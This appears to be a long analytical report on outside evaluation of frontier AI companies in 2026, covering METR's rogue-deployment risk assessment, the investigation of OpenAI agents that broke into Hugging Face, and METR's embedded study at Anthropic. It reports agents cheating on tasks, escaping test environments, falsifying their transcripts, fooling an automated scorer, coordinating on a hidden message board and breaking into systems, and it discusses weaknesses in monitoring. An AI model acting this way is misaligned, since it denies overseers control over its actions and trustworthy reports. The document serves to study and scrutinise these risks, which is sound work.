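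A test of the finished model may also come too late to show how a problem arose. If a model has learned during training to hide a tendency, its final version may behave well in every test the evaluator can think of. Comparing several checkpoints could reveal when the behaviour changed. Some evaluators, such as Apollo, already get more than one checkpoint. Apollo compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier checkpoint, but this is still far from testing a model throughout its training.

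Developers do assess internal use themselves. OpenAI reported no evidence that GPT-5.5 had the tendencies or the long-range autonomy needed to copy itself out of the company or sabotage research. It also found the model slightly more misaligned than its predecessor in most categories of internal coding work, though not severely so. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) both have a section on internal deployment, which takes up less than a page in the Astra card. One proposed remedy is to embed outside teams in the companies.

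The case for keeping the final test is that it takes few resources and allows comparisons. An evaluator needs an account, a few weeks and a stable set of tasks, and can use the same tasks on every developer's next model. Irregular used this approach to show that GPT-5.5's average success rate on Irregular's long attack scenarios was 26%, up from 9% for GPT-5.4, while the cost per success had fallen by a factor of 2.7. A team inside one company would learn far more about that company, but it could not easily make the same comparison with competitors. In the final test, evaluators can also examine something close to what customers will use, including its safeguards, which they cannot do halfway through training.

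These arguments are compatible, since a final test can check the product even if it can't show that the company made it safely. But the comparison depends on tasks that remain hard enough. EconoTimes reports that in the UK institute's hardest attack simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every test, GPT-6 Astra passed 11 before a technical fault stopped the twelfth, and GPT-6.2 Astra passed all 12. The institute will need a harder simulation to measure further progress.

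## METR's Frontier Risk Report on four companies

In its *Frontier Risk Report*, published on 19 May 2026, METR assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In February and March, the four companies let METR test their best internal models and told it how they used and monitored them. METR wanted to know whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It assessed each company's models together with the systems and safeguards around them. METR described the project as a pilot.

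### Why METR assessed companies on a schedule

A test before release misses the weeks or months when the developer's staff are already using the model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. A company may also decide never to sell a model, in which case that test never happens.

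The danger from an agent also depends on the safeguards at the company where it works, which testing the model alone cannot reveal. According to *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a podcast episode from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, two people must approve any access to model weights at Anthropic and OpenAI. An agent with one employee's permissions would therefore need to get past a second person to copy the weights.

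METR settled on the approach in autumn 2025. Its *Progress Report* (2025) describes a plan to periodically assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company and combine the results into a public assessment of the whole industry. METR was looking for about $5 million for this work in 2026.

80,000 Hours says the method is suited to being repeated every six months. With a fixed schedule, a company can't avoid scrutiny by delaying a launch, and evaluators don't have to finish in time for one. But incidents can still happen between assessments, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two months after the report came out.

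### From contract to publication

METR and the companies had no template for the pilot. METR's law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), helped it structure the pilot and negotiate the agreements. Until a company had approved non-public information for the report, it could withdraw without public notice. METR has acknowledged that it offered this option partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

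The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about the models' abilities, their own internal use and monitoring of AI, and the pace of progress. For example, Google told METR that AI assisted with almost all work that involved writing code, according to the newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*.

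METR then had to protect the secrets of four competing companies. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), published on the second day of the window, describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which limits access to certain people within METR. The precautions were justified. METR (2026) later disclosed that in March attackers had stolen one of its keys for running public models, and that in May they had tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive.

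For its own tests, METR used four of its own benchmarks, two by others, and eight open-ended challenges, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). One challenge was to hack METR's infrastructure, and another was to work out how to mimic sunlight. METR ran some evaluations on the companies' internal models and others on public models.

METR next wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report, which is more than 300 pages long. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication. They could comment on it, but METR did not need their approval, as it had for some earlier reports. In response to their comments, METR made minor corrections and added some information.

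### What the companies could keep out

The companies could still redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. But METR decided which redactions were important enough to mention, and it did not tell readers where it had removed some interesting details that supported its main claims.

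METR also admitted that it had objected to relatively few kinds of redaction and had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the assessment. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A commenter on METR's summary concluded, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

These admissions help readers decide how far to trust the report, but readers still can't tell whether a company withdrew. Under the pilot's terms, a fifth company could have seen a worrying draft of its private report and left without the public knowing. METR names Amazon among the companies with which it has piloted frontier risk assessments, but it gives no date, and Amazon may have taken part in a separate project.

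Some of METR's later work did not have the better publication terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto their October review. Anthropic redacted nothing in that review, but it did redact material in METR's deeper assessment that month.

### Means, motive and opportunity

METR organised its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions that agents can take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards. A rogue deployment needs all three, so a company could reduce the risk by removing any one of them.

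On **means**, METR found that agents were doing significant engineering work at the companies. They could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. For example, they could recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. 80,000 Hours reports that METR asked Anthropic's best internal models to tell 16 effective plans for defeating the company's monitoring from 16 ineffective ones, and that the models did little better than chance.

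The evidence on **motive** came mostly from cheating and other misbehaviour. METR collected 44 incidents from public documents, private reports by the companies, and its own tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations into AI* lists escapes from closed test environments, invented results and attempts to hide evidence among them. Agents cheated in at least 16% of their apparently successful runs on METR's hardest tasks. On one programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts.

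An agent that cheats to finish a task is not necessarily trying to escape human control. 80,000 Hours suggests the two could be linked, because an agent that is running out of computing power might take more to complete its task. In one case, the account Opus 4.6 was supposed to use had no credits left, so it searched online for a free model and used that instead. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power, so "motive" in the report means something weaker than the word suggests.

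As for **opportunity**, METR found that the companies' monitoring systems caught many harmful actions but varied in quality and could fail against a skilled adversary. Part of this evidence came from David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring while playing a hostile model. METR thought current models would find it very hard to do what he did, because they needed to reason in writing to solve hard problems, and monitors would have caught Rein almost immediately if they had been able to read his notes.

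METR concluded that agents inside the companies in February and March plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

This finding is more useful than any METR could draw from testing o3. METR attributes the difference to its broader analysis and deeper access, which let it put an upper limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. But that limit applied only to those four weeks, and METR published it nine weeks after they ended.

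### What METR took on trust

METR's confidence in monitoring depended partly on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Such training might have taught a model to write an innocent account of its work that left out its real reasons, and a monitor reading that account would catch less.

METR could check some of this by measuring how well models performed on four benchmarks when they could not reason in writing, and by drawing on experiments on how misleading their reasoning could be. Information about the models' architecture also indicated that they could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. This is good evidence that the models needed written reasoning for hard tasks, but it doesn't show how a company trained them to write it.

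The count of 44 incidents also depended on what the companies noticed and chose to report. A company with poor monitoring might have found few incidents and looked safer than one that searched carefully. Readers also can't calculate an incident rate without knowing how many tasks the agents attempted in total.

The evidence about safeguards was also uneven. An Anthropic employee had arranged Rein's work separately from the pilot, and METR described no similar exercise at Google, Meta or OpenAI, so its view of monitoring at those companies presumably relied more on their own descriptions. Anthropic's weaknesses are better known because it let someone look for them, so they are not good evidence that it is less safe than the others.

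METR could not determine whether agents would seek lasting power if they became better at getting it. It gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misbehaviour and to benchmarks that try to measure a model's tendencies, so it relied mainly on the record of real incidents. That record contains no case of power-seeking, but this is reassuring only if someone would have noticed such a case.

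### A conclusion without a probability

The report can be criticized for giving no numerical estimate of the risk. METR's conclusion uses the word "plausibly", which one reader may take to mean a 5% chance and another 50%. 80,000 Hours dropped the word when it retold the conclusion, saying that models "now have" the means, motive and opportunity. A number would be harder to omit, and it would help readers compare assessments and eventually judge the accuracy of METR's forecasts.

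But a small uncertainty about each agent can become a large one about a company. If each task an agent carries out has the same small, independent chance p of starting a rogue deployment, the chance of at least one in N tasks is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose a company runs 500,000 tasks, each with a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a rogue deployment. The chance of at least one rogue deployment is then 39%. If the per-task chance were ten times lower, the overall chance would be 5%, and if it were ten times higher, more than 99%. These figures are invented, but nobody in early 2026 could measure the per-task chance to within a factor of ten.

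Ajeya Cotra, who led the pilot with Hjalmar Wijk, makes a related argument in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), though not in direct reply to this criticism. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for a few months ahead. She therefore argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge whether the evaluators were competent.

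This is a good reason not to publish a single figure for the overall risk. It is a weaker defence of the pilot, because the public could not see all the evidence and had to rely on METR's judgement about the rest. Knowing how confident METR was would help those readers. METR could have asked several of its researchers a narrow question, such as how likely it was that one of the four companies would discover an unauthorised group of agents by the end of the year, and published the range of their separate estimates.

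### The pilot on the nine dimensions

Compared with the field in January 2026, the pilot was a clear advance in access, scope and scale, but it made less progress in other areas.

| Dimension | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | A long public report that describes its own limits | Unmarked redactions; no word on whether Mythos Preview was among the models tested |
| Access | Unreleased models, raw reasoning and company information | METR mentions no access to the models' weights |
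| Rigour | Several kinds of evidence, including METR's own tests | Four weeks for four companies; a test from the inside at only one |
| Standardisation | One basic process for all four companies, documented under AEF-1 | No agreed rules on what companies must disclose |
| Continuous monitoring | A method that METR can repeat on a schedule | A single snapshot; only a tentative plan to repeat it in late 2026 |
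| Scope | Models, internal use and safeguards together | One kind of risk; no assessment of biological misuse, for example |
| Scale | Four leading developers at the same time | All volunteers, and none of them Chinese |
| Independence | No company payment and no company veto over the public report | Silent exit, free use of models and a need for future access |
| Ecosystem maturity | A process that other evaluators could copy | Only METR had tried it |

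The pilot falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2, the first two AI Assurance Levels. Like an AAL-2 assessment, it examined company practices, but METR had only weeks and relied on the companies' word for some important facts. A longer assessment with access to samples of internal records would have closed much of the gap to AAL-2.

The absence of payment alone does not show that an evaluator is independent. Curi reports complaints that some evaluators, including people at METR, are too close to the companies they would police, and notes that an Anthropic employee recently left to join METR. AI companies and safety officials respond that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at leading developers suit the job. Both points are fair. A second evaluator with no such ties could repeat part of the assessment, but it would need the same access.

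### Governance and culture

The pilot touched on governance where it affected the use of agents. METR looked at what agents had permission to do and how companies supervised them. It knew of no company with strict requirements for human oversight of agents' actions. This finding concerns management as well as technology, because people have to decide how much freedom an agent gets and who reviews its work.

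METR's more reassuring conclusion is that agents could not keep a rogue deployment running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. This depends partly on a company's risk culture, because someone would first have to report a strange computing bill, and managers would have to stop urgent work to make that effort. METR did not set out to assess risk culture, and the kinds of evidence it lists are mainly tests, incidents, technical information and companies' accounts of their practices.

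## The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Three days later, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

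METR's investigation that summer is a test case for a different kind of evaluation, which starts from something models have already done. The *Frontier Risk Report* had drawn on 44 incidents. This investigation covered only one, and METR could read the agents' reasoning at length.

### Who asked for it, and on what terms

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to do the analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The parties reached an agreement on 29 July, ten days after OpenAI noticed the activity, and work began that evening. The three team members, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, describe their work and its limits in detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's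 models for the analysis.

The agreement's seven questions covered which models took part, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed to the incident. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The agreement omitted three topics that METR had recently said such an investigation could cover: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage to security, and the quality of the company's response.

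OpenAI set the period for the investigation as 26 June to 13 July. Its agents had been leaving one another unauthorised messages since May, and they kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems until 19 July.

### Three visits to get the records

OpenAI first planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises. They started with about 80 transcripts that the company had selected, and received about 200 more after asking for a broader set. A full copy of the message board that the agents had used arrived late on the last day. The investigators told OpenAI that they couldn't draw confident conclusions from what they had received.

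On a second visit, the investigators tested how complete their set of transcripts was. Of 100 random messages from the board, 15 were about the attack on Hugging Face, and they could trace only three of those to an agent whose transcript they had. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, picked with a simple search that the investigators could inspect.

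The same test now linked 99 of 100 messages to agents in the set. That result is consistent with a true share of about 95% or more, so few of the agents involved can have been missing from the set. Other evaluators could use this check whenever a company chooses which records they see. It mattered here because the team didn't learn until its third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts.

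The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The investigators could request data but couldn't search the company's systems themselves. They also couldn't run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access either. Encrypting the model was a reasonable precaution, but it ruled out experiments, such as changing the agents' instructions to see whether they would still attack.

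### Letting one model read another's transcripts

The final set contained about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If the average were 5 million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 160 years of full-time work to read them all. The investigators had six days on site, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents searched every transcript for particular kinds of behaviour, rated what they found, and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators read selected passages and checked what they could.

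GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to point out that an agent had plainly been deceptive. It also made ordinary mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data for an early chart. The team noticed no lies but wasn't confident it would have caught one.

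A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called this method unacceptable if models were scheming together. Another asked whether the team could have used a competitor's model instead. Having a second, unrelated model read the same sample would be an improvement, since the two are less likely to share a bias towards the models under investigation. OpenAI would have to give a competitor's software access to its models' private reasoning, or host an openly available model itself.

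### Numbers and motive

About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and were looking for a way to cheat.

The investigators found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how an automated scorer worked and fool it. In July, OpenAI had written that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test, but the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the right answers. They focused on the scorer because they believed it would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. In fact, OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have handed in their answers and passed. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, about 60 were mainly trying to understand and fool the scorer, and about 30 were mainly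 after solutions or other agents' attempts. These figures are rough, because an AI agent did the sorting and the team had no time to check it carefully.

The difference affects the remedy because hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that already had them. An agent trying to fool a scorer also has a reason to tamper with records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contained falsified entries. The falsified entries the team found were small and obvious tests, but subtler ones would have been harder to notice.

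Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one. The team saw little sign that agents were trying to deceive people, as opposed to automated checks. This finding is the most exposed to the weakness of the method, because it depends on a sympathetic reader having missed nothing.

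The records gave no times for individual actions, so the team reconstructed them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control of its systems to alter the board fairly easily. The investigators thought the agents probably hadn't altered it but couldn't rule it out. A forum post, *The agents used better integrity primitives*, points out that the investigators had to work from evidence with no system for guaranteeing its integrity.

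### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI had agreed from the start that the team could publish the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, compared with more than a hundred in the private report, so the team paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context on how the main model had been trained and used. The published report marks many of these gaps and states that OpenAI made no other redactions important to the conclusions.

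OpenAI gave several rounds of comments on the drafts, and the investigators changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. They did not see OpenAI's own report before both came out on 26 August. They acknowledge that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

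One commenter argued that nobody should call such a report independent. That is a fair criticism of the scope and terms of publication, which OpenAI largely controlled, but it goes too far for the findings, which include a different motive from the one OpenAI had first announced and a frank list of missing evidence.

### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report cover much that the agreement with METR left out.

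| Question | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Almost entirely 7 to 13 July | May to late July |
| Motive | Mainly to understand and fool the scorer | Cheating by looking up solutions, prolonged by false beliefs about the scorer |
| Origin of the behaviour | Outside the agreement | Training that rewarded similar cheating may have contributed; the messaging probably grew out of training for teamwork |
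| Missed warnings | Outside the agreement | A team saw agents using a message board in late May |
| Safeguards | Outside the agreement | Monitoring of the agents' reasoning was not running; it would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in |

The technical report says that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, which staff traced to agents in the same kind of evaluation that were already using a message board. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. This is probably true, since a company gains little by inventing an embarrassing story. But the report doesn't explain why the staff gave that advice, or whether they felt free to halt expensive research, which depends partly on risk culture. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings, which METR and Redwood had no mandate to check.

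METR's investigation therefore tells the public a good deal about the agents and very little about the company that was running them.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The three were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

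OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and called this a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) notes that the statement gave no specifics. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also sent its staff a memo.

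Korbak says that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no further details, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on making sure AI systems can be monitored, and Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that he carefully removed sensitive details from what he shared. He believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In their open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time and that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

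Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. Both accounts may be partly true, since someone whose job is to help an evaluator could still share more than a policy allows. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets, but if its policies are as clear as it says, it could publish the part that covers outside evaluators. That would at least show other employees what they may share.

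The dismissals came after METR's report, so they can't have affected it, but they could affect the next one, because an evaluator without direct access to a company's systems depends on employees to learn what to ask for. At OpenAI, the investigators needed staff to explain how the company had selected the transcripts. Several researchers told them that the models had been improvising message boards since at least May. One mentioned that agents had been trained to collaborate, which might explain why they obeyed one another. Both remarks fell outside the seven questions, so a nervous employee could have answered those questions truthfully and left the remarks out, and the investigators would not have known what they had missed.

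Written rules on what staff may discuss can help here, and later contracts with outside assessors address this. The rules need to protect employees who volunteer useful information as well as those who answer direct questions.

### Anthropic's incidents

One of Anthropic's models also got into other organisations' systems, and the company has agreed to let METR examine incidents involving its agents. The published work includes METR's October review of what Anthropic wrote in its risk report about misalignment in high-stakes settings. That review checked the company's written account, whereas the investigators at OpenAI reconstructed events from transcripts and messages.

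The terms also differed, as Anthropic had a veto over the October review and OpenAI had a right to redact. A veto is worse for the public, even if the company never uses it, because readers see only the reviews that the company does not block. For future work on Anthropic's incidents, it will be most useful to know who chose the dates and the records, and whether METR could test them for completeness as it did at OpenAI.

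### What an aviation-style investigation would add

The commenter who objected to the word "independent" wanted outsiders to have "NTSB-level access", referring to the US National Transportation Safety Board. The commenter suggested that legislation could require this access for incidents above a set severity. American airlines must notify the board of an accident immediately and preserve the wreckage and flight recorders. The board can subpoena records and witnesses. It decides which questions to pursue and publishes its own finding of the probable cause. The airline and the manufacturer contribute technical knowledge but don't control what the board publishes.

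With such powers, investigators could have followed the Hugging Face case back to May, asked the on-call staff about the alert in June, and demanded the full set of transcripts on the first day. A duty to preserve evidence might have given them supervised use of the encrypted model and a copy of the message board made before agents gained control of the systems around it.

A duty to report might have helped even earlier. On 5 July, before the break-in, OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal service. It made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations two days later. If companies had to report near misses as well as harm to others, an outsider might have asked about the message board during those two days. Lawmakers would have to set the reporting threshold carefully, because agents misbehave often and a regulator that received thousands of trivial reports could easily overlook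 an important one.

Aviation also makes candour less risky. American law keeps the board's reports out of civil suits for damages, and pilots can report safety problems confidentially to a NASA programme. With a similar channel, AI researchers would not have to choose between giving a narrow answer and risking their jobs.

Even with legal powers, an AI accident board would have to read billions of tokens of evidence. It would need its own computing budget, a model it had reason to trust, and people who understand how companies train and run agents. Most of those people work for the companies or have recently left them.

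## METR's team inside Anthropic

The team that investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days at OpenAI and couldn't search the company's systems. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that outside evaluators could stay at Anthropic indefinitely, with access like an employee's. A team from METR began receiving this access in October. By then METR had spent two months studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Its report on that study is the best evidence so far of what evaluators can learn from inside a company and how much of it they can publish.

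### The pledge and the October terms

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. As part of the plan, every frontier company would host a team of outside evaluators. The team would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how the company trains models as well as the finished models. Amodei compared this to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic committed itself to the step without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to the essay, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

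Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Amodei's pledge is more specific, because a company can work with an auditor without showing it much.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR's access had begun (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), the team's six members can use almost the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also gave them company computers and a place to work.

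Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can redact any non-public information. METR may tell readers that Anthropic has redacted material and whether any finding depends significantly on it. Redactions can still leave a METR conclusion with little published support.

Anthropic has other evaluators too. It works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk, and was in early talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a broad technical role for the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test models and their safeguards, attack them to find weaknesses, and assess whether they behave as their developers intend. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at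 least $1 billion over five years to build up such work. By comparison, METR wanted about $5 million for its assessments of companies in 2026.

That much money could relieve the shortage of evaluators. But Accenture also makes money helping businesses and governments use AI. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter rules out evaluators that have other significant business with the developer, and Accenture would fail that condition if, for example, it earned a lot from installing Anthropic's models for clients. Anthropic concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that nobody has settled how to fund them.

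### Eleven weeks of records and interviews

METR worked on its assessment from 12 August to 29 October and published it on 5 November. It started a month before Amodei's essay, and most of the work came before the October announcement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, or roughly six months of work for one person. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. It took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

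Anthropic gave METR data on its training methods, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. METR also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, surveys of employees, and forecasts of how a future model would perform. Anthropic also shared the date on which each model became available to most employees, a detail Brinsa (2026) highlights in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. With these dates, METR could put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

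The access was better than METR had expected, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and did not get to. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems. METR therefore had to rely on Anthropic's scores for the unreleased models, and might not have noticed if the company had made a mistake in them or left out a disappointing model.

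### How METR arrived at "about twice as fast"

METR first needed a single scale for models tested on different benchmarks. It used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmark results into one score. Such an index has to account for difficulty, because a small gain on a very hard benchmark may represent more progress than a large gain on an easy one.

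METR then compared how quickly the scores rose before and after October 2025:

speed-up = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before

The result was about 1.9. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), by a forum user who redrew METR's graph, puts the recent trend at 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 implies an earlier trend of about 15 points a year. At that earlier pace, Anthropic's models would have needed almost two years to make the gains they made in the year to October 2026.

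| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| AECI under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement from all its evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty in the main estimate. It covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The estimate also depends on METR's assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Other assumptions gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR found that most of them fitted the data about equally well. At 1.1, there would be almost no speed-up to explain. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 is therefore a better guide than the 95% interval to what the index can show by itself.

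METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later gains look too big. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, so the comparison with those developers may be the misleading one. Brinsa adds that Anthropic had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which would also exaggerate the change.

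Adding newer, unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier system card, to 1.9 and made a lasting change of pace more plausible. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos models and otherwise improved at the usual rate. Outsiders could not have included the unreleased models without Anthropic's help.

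A jump may still explain part of the result. When dprkay fitted both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope, the model matched the data quite well, and its slope after the jump was 1.63 times the earlier one. On this reading, Anthropic would still be speeding up, but by less than METR's main figure suggests.

Most of the METR team settled on a roughly twofold speed-up. They also relied on evidence other than the index, much of it not public. The conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks, where success is easy to check. Models may be improving more slowly at harder parts of research, such as deciding which experiment is worth running.

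### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. But by October 2026, METR estimated that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, though it called this estimate substantially uncertain. On that estimate, if Anthropic is now progressing at twice its old rate, it would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's contribution.

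Anthropic's own staff had no consensus. One researcher told METR that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Employees who voted by emoji in informal Slack polls estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

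In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) shows how a twelvefold speed-up for researchers could be consistent with a twofold speed-up in models. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Models improve through more computing power and better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

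Better methods in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, a simple model is

rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, a threefold improvement would take nine times the labour, and a twofold improvement four times. Cotra raises the estimate to roughly ten because ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

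This estimate is close to the 12 in the polls, but only weakly confirms it. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and it would change considerably if experiments depended more on computing power than the model assumes. METR also found in earlier research that people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread that began in 2024, raises a more serious challenge to METR's 80%. OpenAI's progress on Epoch's index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced models that reason at length before answering. Nobody credited the speedup to AI coding assistants, which were too poor at the time. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount, but not until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic benefited later from the same change in training.

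This would fit METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. But OpenAI's faster pace also continued after the change, so Anthropic's continued faster pace isn't in itself evidence that AI is the cause. METR would need separate evidence that AI had become the main cause. It may well have had such evidence, but according to Cotra, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking so.

### What the redactions removed

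METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but not most of its best evidence for them. For example, it reported finding no obvious bottleneck that might stop further acceleration, but its analysis of possible bottlenecks is not public, so readers can't tell which ones it considered.

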